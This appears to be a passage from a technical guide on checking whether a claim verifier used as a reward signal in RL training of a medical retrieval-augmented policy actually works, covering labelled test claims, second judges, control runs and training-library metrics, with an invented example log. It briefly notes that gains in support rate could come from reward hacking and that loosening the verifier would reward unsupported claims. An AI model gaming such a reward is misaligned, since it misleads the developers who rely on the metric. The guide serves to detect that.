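To check whether the verdicts depend on the evidence, a developer needs claims with known labels. The developer can take 50 claims from recent rollouts, each with a passage that a person has confirmed supports it, then mix each passage with four others and apply the system's usual formatting and truncation. Reversing the claim, for example from "weakens lisinopril's effect" to "strengthens lisinopril's effect", gives a contradicted pair. Replacing the supporting passage with an irrelevant one gives a neutral pair.

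If the verifier recognises none of the 50 supported claims, its true success rate on such claims is probably below 6%. Repeating the test with only the supporting passage shows whether the length of the evidence caused the failures, as it may have for Meditron. However, the policy's other claims may be harder to judge than these 50, and the set needs to be updated as the policy changes.

A second judge can check the policy's ordinary claims. In the medical study, GPT-4o-mini served as the second judge and had a support rate of 80.1%, compared with 0% for Meditron. For a fair comparison, the second judge should receive the same claims and evidence text as the verifier, and its prompt should not discourage neutral verdicts.

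Checking a sample is affordable even with an expensive judge. Plesner and colleagues put the cost of grading 1,000 medical answers at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, so 100 answers would cost about $13 with Opus. Their judges applied grading criteria, and checking claims against long passages could cost a different amount.

Strong judges also make mistakes. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all agreed on only 81.5% of 454 criteria. Even when judges agree, they may share an error. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges give only about as much information as two independent ones. People should therefore check some of the second judge's verdicts. Two experts reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts for Plesner and colleagues and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

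### A control run

The check that takes the most compute is to train the policy again with the verifier term switched off, as Ji and colleagues did with α = 0, and compare the two policies' support rates using the same independent judge. The policy should still see the verifier's feedback in the control run. Ji and colleagues also trained a policy with no verifier at all, which scored 0.558 on BERTScore, compared with 0.576 at α = 0. Removing the verifier changes both the reward and the text that the policy reads, so a comparison with that run cannot separate the two effects.

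Only a control run can measure the verifier term's effect on the policy, and this requires at least one more full training run, with several seeds if the effect is small. A higher support rate could also come from reward hacking. If the rate doesn't change, the comparison doesn't show what went wrong.

### Three causes of a high neutral share

A verifier may label most claims neutral because it misses the evidence, because the policy makes unsupported claims, or because retrieval returns nothing relevant. The checks give different results for each cause.

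| Cause | Verifier on known supported pairs | Second judge on the policy's claims | Second judge on the reference answer's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier misses the evidence | Mostly neutral | Many entailed or contradicted | Not needed |
| Policy makes unsupported claims | Mostly entailed | Mostly neutral | Many entailed |
| Retrieval returns nothing relevant | Mostly entailed | Mostly neutral | Mostly neutral |

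The last column shows whether the policy failed to use good evidence or never received any. The second judge compares the reference answer's claims with the passages that the policy retrieved. If the passages support those claims, the policy had useful evidence but wrote something else. If they do not, the cause may be the retriever, the policy's search queries or the collection.

Answers written without a search should be counted separately, because a better retriever cannot help a policy that never searches. When Ji and colleagues tested their medical policies on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the policies answered without searching 98% of the time. Even a perfect verifier would label nearly all claims in those answers neutral.

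### A worked example

The invented log below covers 100 questions at step 120 of a training run, with four answers per question and five claims per answer. The second judge checked a random sample of neutral claims from answers that used a search.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average total reward | 0.26, up from 0.21 at step 20 |
| Groups with no spread in total reward | 1 of 100 |
| Verdicts | 20 entailed, 1,940 neutral, 40 contradicted |
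| Neutral claims in answers without a search | 400 |
| Groups with some spread in φ | 46 of 100 |
| Average standard deviation of φ within groups | 0.06 |
| Known supported claims recognised, five passages | 2 of 50 |
| Known supported claims recognised, one passage | 41 of 50 |
| Second judge on 200 neutral claims | 110 entailed, 12 contradicted, 78 neutral |
| Of those 78, claims where the passages support the reference answer | 30 |

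The total reward looks normal, but the verifier labels 97% of claims neutral. Missing searches account for 400 of the 1,940 neutral verdicts, leaving 1,540 unexplained. The known pairs suggest the verifier can recognise support in one passage but not in five. The second judge found evidence in the same text the verifier received, so truncation is not the main problem.

The second judge disagreed with 122 of the 200 neutral verdicts, or 61%. Another 30 claims (15%) were unsupported even though the policy had useful passages, and for the remaining 48 (24%) the passages did not support the reference answer either. Applied to the 1,540 claims, these shares give roughly 940, 230 and 370 claims, respectively.

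| Reason for the neutral verdict | Estimated claims |
|---|---|
| Verifier missed the evidence | 940 |
| No search | 400 |
| Retrieved passages did not help | 370 |
| Policy ignored useful passages | 230 |

The verifier is the largest problem, and scoring each passage separately would be a sensible first repair. Even a perfect verifier would label about 1,000 of the 2,000 claims neutral. If the developer kept changing the verifier's prompt until the neutral share fell well below 50%, the policy would earn reward for unsupported claims. Reducing the remaining neutral verdicts requires changing retrieval and how the policy searches and writes.

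### What training libraries record

Common training libraries record some of these figures, but mostly for the total reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to GRPO in the TRL training library, lists the metric `frac_reward_zero_std`, which is the share of samples whose group has no spread in total reward. In the worked example it would be 1%, although φ has no spread in 54% of groups.

Another TRL metric, `reward_std`, has changed meaning. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined it as the average standard deviation within groups, but the newer version computes it over the whole batch. If every answer to half the questions earns 1 and every answer to the other half earns 0, the newer figure is 0.5, even though the rewards don't vary within any group.

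TRL also records the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, so a developer who adds φ to the reward as a separate function would see its statistics separately. The medical system multiplies φ by the base reward, so if one function computed the product, TRL would record statistics only for the product. The developer could still record φ without changing the reward by adding a function that returns φ and giving it a weight of zero. The spread within groups would still need a separate calculation.

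Filtering can hide the problem further. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes an option that keeps only questions whose answers differ in reward. The share of groups with no spread in reward is then always zero, so a developer should measure it before filtering.

Nobody appears to have published a validated alarm threshold for verifier collapse. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide for training image and video generators, treats a share of zero-spread groups that stays above 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty. It also recommends watching the average spread, which usually declines earlier. Ji and colleagues use cut-offs of 30% contradicted and 40% entailed, but only to decide when a question needs a larger search budget.

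Whether a fixed threshold raises an alarm also depends on group size. If a verifier labels 97% of claims neutral at random and each answer has five claims, φ has no spread in about 54% of groups of four but only 30% of groups of eight. The 0.5 rule would raise an alarm only in the first case, although the verifier is equally useless in both. A better baseline is the spread of φ on the same rollouts when it is computed from the second judge's verdicts.
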